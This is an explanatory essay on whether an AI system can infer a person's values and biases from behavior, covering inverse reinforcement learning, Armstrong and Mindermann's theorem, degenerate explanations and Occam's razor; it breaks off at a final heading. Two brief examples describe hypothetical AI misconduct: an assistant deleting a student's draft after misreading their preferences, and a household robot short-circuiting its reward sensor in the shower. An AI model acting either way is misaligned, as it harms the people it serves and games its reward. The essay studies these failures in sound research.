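# Can values and rationality be inferred together from behavior?

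## Why would an AI need to separate what people want from how well they pursue it?

People often work out what someone wants by watching what they do. Researchers would like AI systems to infer values from behavior in the same way, so that a machine could serve a person without a written list of the person's wishes. This is difficult because behavior depends on both what a person wants and how skilled they are at getting it, and an observer sees only the behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, gave the problem the mathematical form in which AI researchers now discuss it.

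*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difficulty with a graduate student who has a paper to write. The student expects the writing to take two weeks, starts a month ahead to be safe, and misses the deadline anyway. Almost anyone who hears this concludes that the student wanted to finish on time and underestimated the work. But an observer who saw only the dates, and not the student's expectations, could instead conclude that the student wanted to finish even later and overestimated how long the writing would take. That explanation is silly, but it is consistent with the dates.

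Other wrong readings are more plausible and could do more damage. Suppose the observer attributes the student's late nights to the common tendency to overvalue immediate pleasures. The observer may then conclude that the student enjoys writing late at night for its own sake. Shah and colleagues point out that an AI system with that belief might delete the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

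The student shows what psychologists call the planning fallacy, the habit of expecting one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most such projects run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, telephoned 37 psychology students who were near the end of their honors theses and asked when they would hand them in. On average, the students predicted 33.9 days and took 55.5, and fewer than a third finished in the time they had predicted. They also predicted when they would finish if everything went as badly as it could, and fewer than half had finished even by then. The predictions were still informative, since students who expected to take longer tended to do so (the correlation was 0.77). But most students underestimated the time they needed, so an observer who expects people's errors to cancel out will misjudge them.

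### Policies, rewards and planners

Armstrong and Mindermann place the person in an environment with a set of states, which are the situations that can arise, and a set of actions. A *policy*, written π, is a complete description of what the person would do in every situation, including situations that never come up. A *reward function*, written R, gives each situation and action a number for how much the person values it. It is the formal stand-in for values. Between the two sits the *planner*, p, a function that takes a reward function and returns a policy:

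p(R) = π

The planner contains all of a person's rationality and biases, including foresight, forgetfulness, impatience, and optimistic guesses about how long a paper will take. A perfectly rational agent's planner would return the best available policy for any reward function. Real people's planners work differently, and nobody has written down how.

A *decomposition* of a policy, also called a compatible pair, is a planner and a reward function that together produce it. The student's policy has at least two. In one, R assigns high reward to submitting by the deadline and p underestimates writing times. In the other, R assigns high reward to lateness and p overestimates writing times. If the two errors are the right size, both pairs produce the same π, with all the same start dates and missed deadlines.

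They disagree about what would help. *Regret* measures how much that matters: it is the value lost by following a given policy instead of the best one for the true reward function. If V(π) is the total reward that a policy can expect to collect, and V(best) is the most that any policy could collect, then

regret of π = V(best) − V(π)

Suppose submitting on time is worth 1 to the student and missing the deadline is worth 0. Two assistants could both predict the student's behavior perfectly but infer different reward functions. The one that finds the true reward function makes the student start earlier, so the student submits on time and the regret is 0. The one that wrongly infers that the student likes being late delays the start further, so the student misses the deadline and the regret is 1, the maximum in this example.

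### Inferring rewards from behavior

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can, and somebody has to supply the reward function. This is easy for chess (1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw) but much harder for cleaning a table. *Inverse reinforcement learning* instead infers a reward function from observed behavior. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and two years later he and Andrew Ng defined it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behavior. Assuming that the behavior is optimal fixes the planner in advance and leaves only the reward function to find.

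Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reason for inferring a reward function instead of just copying behavior, which is that a reward function can guide a machine in situations the demonstrations never covered. In the largest published application they know of, Barnes and colleagues used data from 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travelers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery. The resulting recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24%.

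Even if we assume a person behaves optimally, many reward functions fit the same policy. For example, doubling every number in R doesn't change any choice. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this kind of ambiguity as harmless because it preserves the order of the person's preferences, and they note that observers can resolve other kinds by watching an optimal agent in enough different environments. An unknown planner is a worse problem, because watching the student write twenty more papers, or switch to writing grant proposals, may not settle whether the lateness was a goal or a mistake.

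Most later work drops strict optimality in favor of *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that people choose better actions with exponentially higher probability, so that their errors are random noise. The probability of an action a in a state s is proportional to

exp(Q(s, a) / σ)

where Q(s, a) is the value of taking that action now and acting well afterwards, and σ sets the amount of noise. Take two actions worth 2 and 1. With σ at 1, the person picks the better one about 73% of the time, and with σ at 0.5, about 88%. As σ falls toward zero the person becomes perfectly rational, and as it grows the choice approaches a coin flip. Economists use the same formula with a different story behind it: the person always picks what is best, and the apparent randomness comes from things the person can see and the researcher can't. The formula has a decent record. Rawat and Rust report that Ziebart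 and colleagues used a method of this family to predict nearly 80% of the routes that Pittsburgh taxi drivers took in data they had held back. It remains in current use in robotics, where *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) models human demonstrations this way.

The problem appears when an observer uses the formula to infer values from behavior. Under Boltzmann rationality with σ at 1, the difference in value between two actions equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. If the student starts too late on nine papers out of ten, the observer mistakes the habit for a preference and concludes that starting too late is worth about 2.2 units (the logarithm of 9) more to the student than starting in good time. Armstrong and Mindermann cite experiments by Evans and colleagues in which repeated suboptimal actions distorted the inference in this way. *Learning the Preferences of a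 Learning Agent* (2026) also criticizes the assumption itself, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would have to know the value of every action exactly, and the student doesn't know how long a paper takes.

A similar problem arises in training language models. Developers train them partly on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and training pushes the model toward the ones they choose. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, object that this practice treats behavior as a faithful guide to preference, and they prove a result about when an observer could detect a mismatch between the two. In their model, a user chooses repeatedly among options that succeed or fail with unknown probabilities, and learns from the results. If the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that succeeds 40% of the time will seem to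 succeed 70% of the time. The user will then choose exactly as an unbiased user would if the true rate were 70%, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user they are watching, however long they watch.

That result applies when the distortion is fixed and the observer never sees the outcomes. Confirmation bias leads people to discount bad news about what they already believe in. Biechy and colleagues show that an observer can expose this bias by forcing a run of failures and seeing whether the user gives up on the option. They leave open whether watching alone could ever expose it.

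### Christiano's easy goal inference problem

In 2015 Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend), described a problem in which an observer has unlimited computing power and a person's complete policy, a lookup table of what the person would do after any sequence of observations. The observer must find "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation" to what the person wants. Christiano called this the easy goal inference problem and judged it wide open, which suggests that more data and better computers would not be enough to infer what people want.

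This setting gives the observer a great deal of information. In *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah, the first author of the paper with the student in it, discusses the same setting and lets the observer put a person into a simulated world of any complexity, with false memories of their life so far, and see what they do. Talking is also behavior, so the table includes the person's answer to every question anyone might ask.

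A table of what a person would do doesn't identify the person's mistakes. An AI that looks up what the person would do, and does it, only matches the person. A more accurate table makes for a better copy, and in Christiano's words a perfect one "will take us exactly to human mimicry and no farther." An assistant with the student's full table would start the paper when the student would have started, and miss the deadline when the student would have missed it. To do better, it must know where to depart from the table. It should discard the student's hopeful estimate and keep the wish to submit on time. Instructions about what to discard amount to a model of the student's mistakes, and therefore a view about the planner. Christiano therefore calls the error model "the main affair" in this kind of research, where others had treated it as an afterthought.

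For many purposes, copying a person's behavior is good enough. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved that their algorithm performs nearly as well as the expert it learns from, measured by the expert's own reward function, even though it may never recover that function. This is a strong guarantee when the expert is good, but it doesn't cover performing better than the expert.

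Boltzmann rationality can let a machine do better than the person it learns from, because it treats the noise in the person's behavior as mistakes. Under this assumption, the machine can remove the noise by always taking the action with the highest inferred value, which is the one the person takes most often. This helps when a driver occasionally misses a turn, but when the student starts too late nine times out of ten, the machine's policy is to start too late every time.

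Christiano grants that simple error models work well in narrow domains, where people behave more or less rationally, such as driving from one place to another. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Researchers draw the same distinction between *narrow value learning*, which infers goals for a limited task, and *ambitious value learning*, which aims to infer a person's values well enough to act on them far beyond what that person could do. The argument about mistakes applies mainly to ambitious value learning, and some researchers think AI can serve people without it.

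Christiano was pessimistic about writing down a better error model. He argued that human decisions come from a tangle of processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, not from a rational agent with some noise added. He thought the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimizing was something like reproductive success, which few people would want an assistant to pursue for them. He expected that describing how people fall short of their goals would be about as hard as describing human behavior in full. He also thought it quite possible that cognitive scientists would eventually conclude that the question was badly posed.

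Asking people what they want doesn't help much either. In the discussion under Shah's essay, one reader proposed that an AI should first learn how people want their lives to go and infer everything else from there. Shah replied that this plan also contains an error model, which assumes that people may be mistaken in anything they do except say how they want their lives to go. Shah thought this model was better than most, but still possibly wrong. For example, people say they want to be free from an AI's influence, but they might have been better off hearing its arguments. The reader conceded the point about error and said they were almost certainly mistaken about how they wanted their own life to go.

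The usual methods of machine learning can't supply the error model either. They train a model to make accurate predictions, and the two decompositions of the student's policy make identical predictions, so accuracy can't distinguish the hopeful student from the one who wants to be late. Christiano presented this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. Two years later, Armstrong and Mindermann proved that with no restriction on the planner, a policy is compatible with every reward function.

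## Why does any behavior fit every set of values?

Armstrong and Mindermann released the first version of their proof in December 2017 and presented it at the NeurIPS machine learning conference a year later. Like Christiano, they begin with an observer who knows the person's whole policy. The observer also knows the environment completely, including where the person starts, which actions are available, and how likely each action is to lead from one state to another. Watching the person longer would teach the observer nothing, because the observer can already predict every action.

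Only the reward function and the planner are unknown. Rewards may be any numbers from −1 to 1, and the planner may be any function. For convenience, we assume that the person always takes the same action in the same state, and that only the current state matters. The second assumption rules out little, because a state can include everything that has happened so far.

### The theorem and its proof

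Theorem 1 has two parts:

- For every policy π and every reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π.
- For every planner p and every policy π that p can produce, there is a reward function R such that p(R) = π.

To prove the first part, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward function R, so p(R) = π. The second part is true by definition, since a planner that can produce π must produce it for some reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann call the proof trivial.

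A policy puts no limit on the reward function and only a slight limit on the planner. If a person eats cake, the observer can rule out a planner that returns "eat salad" for every reward function, but not much else.

The planner in the proof ignores the reward function, but the result still holds if we require the planner to respond to it. For any reward function R, we can define a planner that returns π for R and the best possible policy for every other reward function. This planner is perfectly rational for every set of values except, perhaps, the one the person has. Such a planner is implausible, but we judge it so because of what we already think about people, not because of anything in the policy.

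### Three explanations of a slice of cake

Suppose a person at a lunch counter can choose cake or salad, and takes the cake. Armstrong and Mindermann show how to build three *degenerate pairs* for this policy or any other. These decompositions fit the policy by a trivial construction but don't give a believable account of the person.

One explanation uses the *indifferent planner* from the proof, which returns the observed policy for every reward function. The reward function can therefore be zero everywhere, which means the person takes the cake without caring what they eat.

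Another uses the *greedy planner*, which always takes the action with the highest immediate reward. It reproduces the policy if the reward is 1 for whatever the person does in each state and 0 for everything else. Cake is then worth 1 and salad 0, so the greedy planner chooses cake. Under this reward, the person wants only to do what they already do, and always succeeds. The same construction would give the student with the late paper a reward of 1 for each late start.

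The last pair reverses the greedy pair. For any planner p, the negated planner −p treats each reward function as p would treat its opposite:

−p(R) = p(−R)

The negated greedy planner therefore takes the action with the lowest reward. If we also reverse the reward function, cake is worth −1 and salad 0, so the planner still chooses cake. Under this interpretation, the person dislikes cake and always makes the worst available choice.

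| Degenerate pair | Cake | Salad | How the planner chooses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent planner, zero reward | 0 | 0 | Follows the policy regardless | Cake |
| Greedy planner, reward for following the policy | 1 | 0 | Takes the highest reward | Cake |
| Both reversed | −1 | 0 | Takes the lowest reward | Cake |

The pairs also differ in how well the person is doing. In the indifferent and greedy pairs, the person never makes a mistake and has no regret, while in the reversed pair the person loses a point at every step.

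Reversal works on any pair because the two minus signs cancel, so −p(−R) = p(R). If a psychologist worked out a detailed and believable account of someone's values and biases, reversing both would give an account with the opposite values that predicts exactly the same behavior. The reversed values are sometimes plausible, too. When someone takes cake over salad at a single lunch, we can't tell whether they love cake or are a dieter who values the salad more but gave in to temptation.

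### What a wrong guess can cost

Now suppose an assistant chooses the person's lunch. The person actually likes cake, with a reward of 1, and dislikes salad, with a reward of −1. If the assistant has inferred the right reward function, it serves cake and the regret is 0. If it has inferred the reversed reward function, it serves salad, and the person gets −1 instead of 1. The regret is then 2, the largest possible for one meal when rewards run from −1 to 1.

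An assistant that tosses a coin gives the person 0 on average, so the expected regret is 1. It would also be 1 if the person hated cake and loved salad. No other strategy has a lower worst-case regret. If the assistant serves cake with probability q, the expected regret is 2 − 2q for a cake lover and 2q for a cake hater. These add up to 2, so the larger of them is at least 1.

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, proved a general version of this. Whatever policy the assistant follows, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret that any policy could have:

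max over R of regret(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of regret(π′, R)

Their paper is about machines that learn from a faulty reward signal. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and produces the highest possible reading. If any reading could be wrong in any way, the robot can't tell whether to distrust the reading from the shower or the readings from baking cakes.

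The proof pairs each reward function R with its mirror image, −R. (Everitt and colleagues use rewards from 0 to 1, so their mirror image is 1 − R, but the argument is the same.) For each pair, they choose distortions that make the machine's data identical in both cases, so the machine must also act identically in both. If it earns V under R, it earns −V under −R. Let M be the most that any policy could earn under R, and m the least. Then

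regret under R = M − V

regret under −R = V − m

The two regrets add up to M − m, the largest regret possible under R, so at least one of them must be half of that or more. Choosing the R with the widest gap between M and m gives the bound.

Armstrong and Mindermann apply this result by treating the person's behavior as the faulty signal and the planner as the source of the fault. One reviewer for NeurIPS 2018 (then called NIPS) thought this similarity left little new in the no-free-lunch result, and advised them to emphasize their argument about simplicity more.

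The bound describes the worst case, and a typical guess may do better. But in the lunch example, the coin toss gets the best possible guarantee without using any information about the person. If every planner is allowed, even complete knowledge of the person's policy doesn't improve that guarantee.

### Armstrong's button-pressing agent

The problem remains even when the observer knows exactly how an agent works. Armstrong's essay *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever* describes an agent called H that can press two buttons, B(0) and B(1), while an outsider controls a third button, X. H's complete algorithm is to press B(0) every turn, switch to B(1) when the outsider presses X, switch back when the outsider presses X again, and shut off after a fixed number of turns.

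Armstrong suggests three things that H might value:

- H might value pressing B(0). Pressing X then overrides what H wants, much as forced brain surgery might.
- H might value pressing B(1). Pressing X then sets H free, like a release from tiresome social obligations.
- H might value whichever button it is currently pressing. Pressing X then changes H's tastes, and H is fully rational throughout.

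Suppose H runs for ten turns, the outsider presses X once, after the sixth, and each press of the button H values is worth one point. H presses B(0) six times and B(1) four times. If H values B(0), it scores 6 out of 10, and an assistant should never press X. If H values B(1), it scores 4, and the assistant should press X only once, at the start. If H values whichever button it is pressing, it scores 10, and X doesn't matter.

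When the essay reappeared on the Alignment Forum, a reader asked Armstrong why these three reward functions were more natural than, say, the total number of button presses. H would also score 10 out of 10 on that function, and nothing in H's algorithm makes any of the four more natural than the others. The first three seem natural because we can imagine a person in H's position and tell a story about them.

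### Why the missing assumption is about planners

An observer who reasons with probabilities meets the same difficulty. To learn about a reward function R from a policy π, the observer needs to know how likely π would be if R were true. That depends on the planner, so the observer has to consider every planner and weight it by how probable it is:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) · P(p), summed over all planners p

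P(p) is the probability of each planner before the observer sees any behavior. Without it, P(π | R) is undefined, so the observer can't update.

In the lunch example, the observer's conclusion depends heavily on P(p). Suppose the person is equally likely to prefer cake or salad, and has either a sensible planner, which always takes the option the person prefers, or one that always takes the other. An observer who starts out 90% confident that the planner is sensible, and then sees the person take cake, should be 90% confident that the person prefers cake. An observer who starts out only 10% confident that the planner is sensible should end up only 10% confident that the person prefers cake. If the observer thinks the two planners are equally likely, the choice reveals nothing about what the person prefers.

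After the first lunch, watching a thousand more would not change the observer's confidence, because a cake lover with the sensible planner and a salad lover with the perverse planner both take cake every time.

Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to the philosopher David Hume's argument that facts about what *is* never establish what *ought* to be without a further premise. They treat behavior as the "is", the reward function as the "ought", and an assumption about the planner as the further premise. The comparison is loose, since whether someone likes cake seems to be a fact about them rather than a moral question. It fits better when an assistant has to act, because deciding that a late start was a mistake amounts to deciding that the assistant ought to correct it.

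### How this differs from ordinary ambiguity

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) sorts the familiar ambiguities, which arise even when the agent is optimal, into two groups.

Some ambiguity comes only from how we write rewards down. An optimal agent makes the same choices if we add the same amount to every reward or multiply every reward by the same positive number, so rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. Amin and Singh also include constant reward functions in this kind of ambiguity. Any behavior is optimal for an agent that values everything equally, so no experiment can rule out that an agent has no preferences.

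Other ambiguity comes from watching the agent in too few environments. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to a spot x. It may value only x, or it may also put a smaller value on a spot y that it passes along the way. An observer can tell which is true by moving the walls. In one of Amin and Singh's mazes, the agent goes to y when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, which shows how much it values y compared with x.

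Amin and Singh prove that an observer who can design any environment needs only a few to infer an agent's values. The observer first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst. Then, for every other state, the observer offers a choice between staying there and a gamble between the best and the worst, and adjusts the odds until the agent is nearly indifferent. The number of environments needed grows with the logarithm of the number of states, so doubling the number of states adds only a few more. Using a single environment works much worse. In their simulations on a ten-by-ten grid, where the most valuable square was worth 10, the best single-environment method misjudged the value of some square by more than 5.

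*Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) proves a similar result for a form of Boltzmann rationality in which the observer knows the amount of noise. In an environment with 10 states and 4 actions, the reward function consists of 40 numbers. The policy provides only 30 independent numbers, because the probabilities in each state must add up to 1, so 10 remain unknown. The observer can't tell how much of an action's appeal comes from its immediate reward and how much from where it leads. But the observer can determine all the rewards, except for a constant added to every one, by watching people with the same reward function in two sufficiently different environments or with sufficiently different degrees of patience.

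Both results depend on knowing the planner. Amin and Singh assume that the agent behaves optimally. If their procedure were used on an agent that always chose the worst option, it would identify the worst state as the best and return the reward function with its sign reversed, to any precision the observer chose.

Observing the agent in more environments wouldn't reveal the error, because the reversed pair also predicts what the agent does in those environments. Theorem 1 covers this case, since we can treat any collection of environments as one large environment, with a single policy that describes what the agent does in all of them.

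### Which assumptions can a critic reject?

The proof assumes that the observer knows a person's entire policy. A real observer knows less, which makes the inference harder, so rejecting this assumption wouldn't help a critic. But a critic could reasonably reject several of the proof's other assumptions.

One reason is that the agent's policy is the only evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example where looking inside the agent would help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a full house that only a pair of tens in Bob's hand could beat. She calls Bob's bet instead of folding. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob probably has a weaker hand. Or she may be attracted to Bob, want to flatter him by letting him win, and have concluded from his confident play that he has the tens. The two reward functions are exact opposites, and both explain the call.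 But if we could read Alice's algorithm, we could see whether she estimates her chances from the cards and calls when they are good, or estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad.

This works only if we know what the parts of the algorithm mean. A program may have a variable labeled "probability of winning", but a brain has no such labels, so an observer would need further assumptions to supply them.

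A critic can also deny that every agent has a reward function to find. One reader of Armstrong's essay pointed out that a retractable pen also changes its behavior when someone presses a button, and asked what the pen's values were. The reader suggested that the framework applies only to systems that predict the results of their actions and choose the action that scores best, as a chess computer does. Armstrong replied that many human values are like H's, swayed by things that may or may not be relevant to them. The problem also arises for chess computers. A program that goes to great lengths to keep its bishops may value bishops, or it may be trying to win but overestimating their usefulness.

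The regret bound needs the additional assumption that whenever a reward function is possible, its negative is too. A critic who thinks that nobody wants to be miserable can reject this assumption, and the bound may then no longer hold. Theorem 1 would still hold, because it applies separately to each reward function that remains.

Another conference reviewer doubted that the result mattered in practice, noting that ambiguity in rewards was already well known and that existing methods performed well enough despite it, sometimes with guarantees. This point is fair for tasks where matching a competent person is enough, as Abbeel and Ng's guarantee shows. It is less reassuring when an assistant is supposed to correct the person's mistakes.

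The easiest assumption to challenge is that any planner is possible. If we assume instead that people do better than chance at getting what they want, then a person who takes cake over salad must prefer cake, which rules out the reversed pair. But observing more lunches could not show that this rule is true, and it gives the wrong answer for the dieter. Armstrong at first thought that an observer might not need a rule about people, because a general preference for simple explanations might be enough to choose among the compatible pairs.

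## Why does choosing the simplest explanation not settle the matter?

When many theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule fails here, and they give this argument much more space than the no-free-lunch result. When they defined simplicity precisely, the degenerate pairs turned out to be very simple, even though "they like cake and take what they like" sounds simpler than "they hate cake and always take what they hate."

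### Simplicity as program length

Their measure is *Kolmogorov complexity* (K), the length in bits of the shortest computer program that outputs an object. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has low complexity, because a one-line program can print it. The results of a million coin tosses almost always have a complexity of about a million bits, because no program that prints them is much shorter than one that lists them all.

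A simplicity prior gives each hypothesis a probability, before any data come in, that shrinks as its complexity grows:

P(hypothesis) ∝ 2^(−K)

Each extra bit needed to describe a hypothesis halves its prior probability. If two hypotheses fit the data equally well and one needs ten more bits, the odds are 2^10, or about 1,000 to 1, in favor of the shorter one.

For most kinds of learning, a prior like this gets around the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no method does better than any other on average across all possible problems. Suppose an observer has seen 19 digits that alternate between 0 and 1, and has to guess the next one. If every string of 20 digits is equally likely, the first 19 are no help, and any guess has a 50% chance of being right. Under a simplicity prior, the observer should expect the alternation to continue, because a program for a string that breaks the pattern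 must also describe the exception. If that takes ten more bits, the observer can be 99.9% confident.

The observer could try the same approach for values by considering every pair of planner and reward function that produces the person's policy. Each pair would get a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the length of the shortest program that outputs both the planner and the reward function. These weights would supply the missing probabilities for planners without any assumptions about people.

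### Why the degenerate pairs are so simple

Any program for a compatible planner and reward function can produce the policy with one added instruction, which runs the planner on the reward function. A few more instructions turn the policy into the indifferent planner or into a reward for following it, and reversing a pair also takes only a few. All three degenerate pairs can therefore be built by adding a few instructions to the program for any compatible pair.

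These steps are short to write in ordinary programming languages. The greedy planner, for example, needs only a loop that checks each action and keeps the one with the highest reward so far.

Kolmogorov complexity depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the program "0" outputs a believable account of a particular person, and every other account takes millions of bits. Occam's razor would give the right answer in that language, but only because the designer had built that answer into it. For any two languages, an object's complexity can differ by at most a fixed constant, the length of a program that translates between them. But that constant can be enormous, and which languages count as reasonable is a long-standing open question.

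Armstrong and Mindermann therefore define the property they need. They call a language *c-reasonable* if building a degenerate pair from any compatible pair, or reversing a pair, never adds more than c bits. They don't give a value for c and require only that it is low enough to seem reasonable.

Proposition 7 follows quickly. Take the simplest pair that produces the policy, and build a degenerate pair from it. In a c-reasonable language, this adds at most c bits:

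K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(simplest compatible pair) + c

If the simplest pair takes a million bits and c is 200, none of the degenerate pairs takes more than 1,000,200.

Proposition 8 makes a similar claim about reversal:

|K(−p, −R) − K(p, R)| ≤ c

The limit applies in both directions, because reversing a pair twice restores the original. It also applies to every pair, including the one we most want to find, so a detailed account of someone's values and biases can be at most c bits simpler than an account that attributes the opposite values to them.

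Both propositions are proved for any c-reasonable language, but neither shows that Occam's razor would choose the wrong pair. They limit how far apart the pairs' complexities can be but don't determine which pair is simplest.

### Is the believable account more complex?

To show that Occam's razor would pick the wrong explanation, Armstrong and Mindermann need a further claim, Conjecture 9. It says that the *intended pair*, the decomposition that people would accept as a reasonable account of someone's values and biases, is not close to being the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for the conjecture but do not prove it. A proof would need a formal definition of "reasonable", and they point out that anyone who had one would probably have solved the original problem already.

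One argument is that the intended pair has to contain a lot of detail. In experiments by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods, an effect called anchoring. The intended pair must include the fact that anchoring exists, how strongly it affects this particular person, and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs need no such detail, because they make the person's regret either zero everywhere or the same at every step.

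Judging other people feels easy, so we may not notice how much detail it involves. Armstrong and Mindermann compare it to social skills, which most people use without effort but are very hard to write as a program.

A person's policy is also very complex, though, so the amount of detail doesn't settle the question. The answer depends on whether the intended pair contains information that the policy lacks. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it does, because people can agree about what someone did and still disagree about whether it was a mistake. They cite Joan Miller's finding that Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behavior. They also cite Slovic and Tversky, who asked people about the Allais paradox, a pair of choices between gambles where many people violate a standard rule of rational choice. The participants disagreed about which answer was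 rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one side. If the judgment depends on who makes it and what they have just heard, choosing one pair adds information about the judge that the policy lacks.

Finally, Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people have studied human rationality for thousands of years without finding a simple rule for inferring values from behavior. They say this suggests that no such rule exists, but doesn't prove it.

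One NIPS reviewer thought the draft relied on the strong and unjustified assumption that facts about a person's biases remain complex even when the policy is known. The reviewer also wanted an upper limit on the constant c. The response persuaded the reviewer about the assumption, but the published paper still gives no limit on c.

### Would it help to count running time?

Kolmogorov complexity doesn't depend on how long a program runs, which might seem to give the greedy pair an unfair advantage. To choose among ten actions, the greedy planner looks up the reward for each one, and each lookup runs the person's whole policy. The pair therefore requires about ten times as much computation as the policy alone.

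In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann consider two measures that include running time:

Kt = program length + log(running time)

KT = program length + running time

Neither gets rid of the indifferent pair. Its planner never looks at the reward function, so it runs about as fast as the policy.

The greedy pair is harder to defend, but its penalty under Kt is small. Kt adds the logarithm of running time, so in base 2, running ten times as long adds only about 3.3 bits. Under KT the penalty could be huge, so Armstrong and Mindermann let the planner read the reward function's source code. The planner can then detect that the code is just the policy inside a wrapper, remove the wrapper, and run the policy once. They only sketch the proof, which for the greedy pair and its reverse depends on planners being able to read code.

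Others suggested limiting the complexity of only one part of the pair. Limiting the reward function still allows the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero everywhere, and limiting the planner still allows the greedy pair, whose planner is a short loop.

Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would allow mixtures of them. For example, an observer could use the indifferent pair to explain what someone eats on weekdays and the greedy pair to explain what they eat on weekends. The planner would then contain the weekday part of the policy, and the reward function would contain the weekend part. The observer could divide the complexity in any proportion by moving the split.

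### Would the argument also defeat physics?

Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI safety researcher, replied that the argument seems to prove too much. Physicists try to explain everything that happens, E, by finding laws L and initial conditions C that produce it:

L(C) = E

This has the same form as p(R) = π and also has degenerate solutions. The universe could have begun as an empty void, with a single law that E then happens. Or the initial conditions could be E itself, with laws that do nothing.

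These pairs fit all the data, but they give absurd answers about what would have happened under different conditions. Suppose we ask whether anyone would have launched nuclear missiles if somebody had posted the launch codes on the internet. To find out, we change the conditions and apply the same laws. The law "E happens" implies that everything would have gone exactly as it did, so posting the codes would have been harmless.

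Kokotajlo argued that the argument for Conjecture 9 also applies to physics. The true laws and initial conditions are complex, they contain information that the list of events does not, and physicists still haven't finished looking for them after centuries. Yet many people believe that we could in principle find them using Occam's razor, given enough data and computing power. He concluded that if the argument fails for physics, it gives us little reason to give up on using the razor to infer values.

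One commenter pointed out that the laws of physics turn each state of the world into the next, so the history of the universe contains a vast number of examples of the same laws acting on different states. But an observer of a person sees only one policy, which the planner produced from one reward function, and never sees what the same planner would do with a different one.

Kokotajlo disputed the argument from reversal. He argued that if the razor can't distinguish a pair from its reverse, then it can't distinguish any scientific theory from a version with two changes that cancel out. Since the razor works in science, he thought something must be wrong with the argument. Armstrong replied that the razor does work in other fields, and that this only shows how unusual the problem of values is.

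Armstrong's argument is the stronger one in this exchange. Swapping the words "positive" and "negative" wherever they describe electric charge would leave every prediction in physics unchanged, including predictions about experiments that nobody has run. The reversed pair also predicts everything the person does, but an assistant takes the reward function out of the pair and pursues it with a better planner. The two minus signs then no longer cancel, and the assistant gives salad to a person who loves cake.

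### The Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis

In his other, more direct objection, Kokotajlo pointed out that Propositions 7 and 8 do not rule out what he called the *Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis*, which is that the intended pair happens to be the simplest way to generate the policy.

The indifferent planner has to contain the person's whole policy, so its program needs some way of producing that policy. The shortest way might be to write down what the person values and how their mind works, and then calculate what they would do. In that case, the indifferent pair would contain the intended pair plus some extra code, so it would be longer. An observer who tried programs from shortest to longest would reach the intended pair first.

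Suppose, for illustration, that the intended pair takes 1,000,000 bits, and that turning a policy into the indifferent pair adds 10 bits to the shortest program for the policy. Which pair is simpler then depends on the length of that program.

| Shortest program for the policy | Intended pair | Indifferent pair | Odds under the simplicity prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goes through the person's values and biases: 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 1,000,010 bits | About 1,000 to 1 for the intended pair |
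| Doesn't mention values: 999,980 bits | 1,000,000 bits | 999,990 bits | About 1,000 to 1 for the indifferent pair |

Both rows are consistent with Proposition 7. Under the proposition, pairs count as comparable if their complexities differ by at most c bits. If c is 200, the odds between two comparable pairs can exceed 10^60 to 1. So we can conclude very little from the proposition until we know the size and direction of the difference.

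The number of rival decompositions also matters. One commenter argued that many decompositions must be about as complex as the correct one, so the correct one is very unlikely to be the simplest. Kokotajlo answered that similar complexity isn't equal complexity. Adding a small twist to a good theory always gives a slightly different one, but the twist makes it longer, so Occam's razor still favors the original. This reply works against a single rival, since one that takes ten more bits to describe gets only about a thousandth of the correct one's weight. But 1,024 such rivals together would weigh as much as the correct one, and the observer could then be no more than 50% confident in it.

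An observer can be even less confident about ruling out reversal, because the two descriptions are so alike. Suppose the reversed pair needs two extra bits for its minus signs. The odds are then 4 to 1 against it, so an observer choosing between the two would be 80% confident that the person likes cake. If an assistant then serves cake, it has a 20% chance of losing 2 points, so the expected regret is 0.4, compared with 1 for the coin toss. But in another language, "take the lowest" might be as short as "take the highest", and −1 no longer to write than 1. The two pairs would then be equally likely, and the observer could do no better than a coin toss.

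### Does the intended pair contain extra information?

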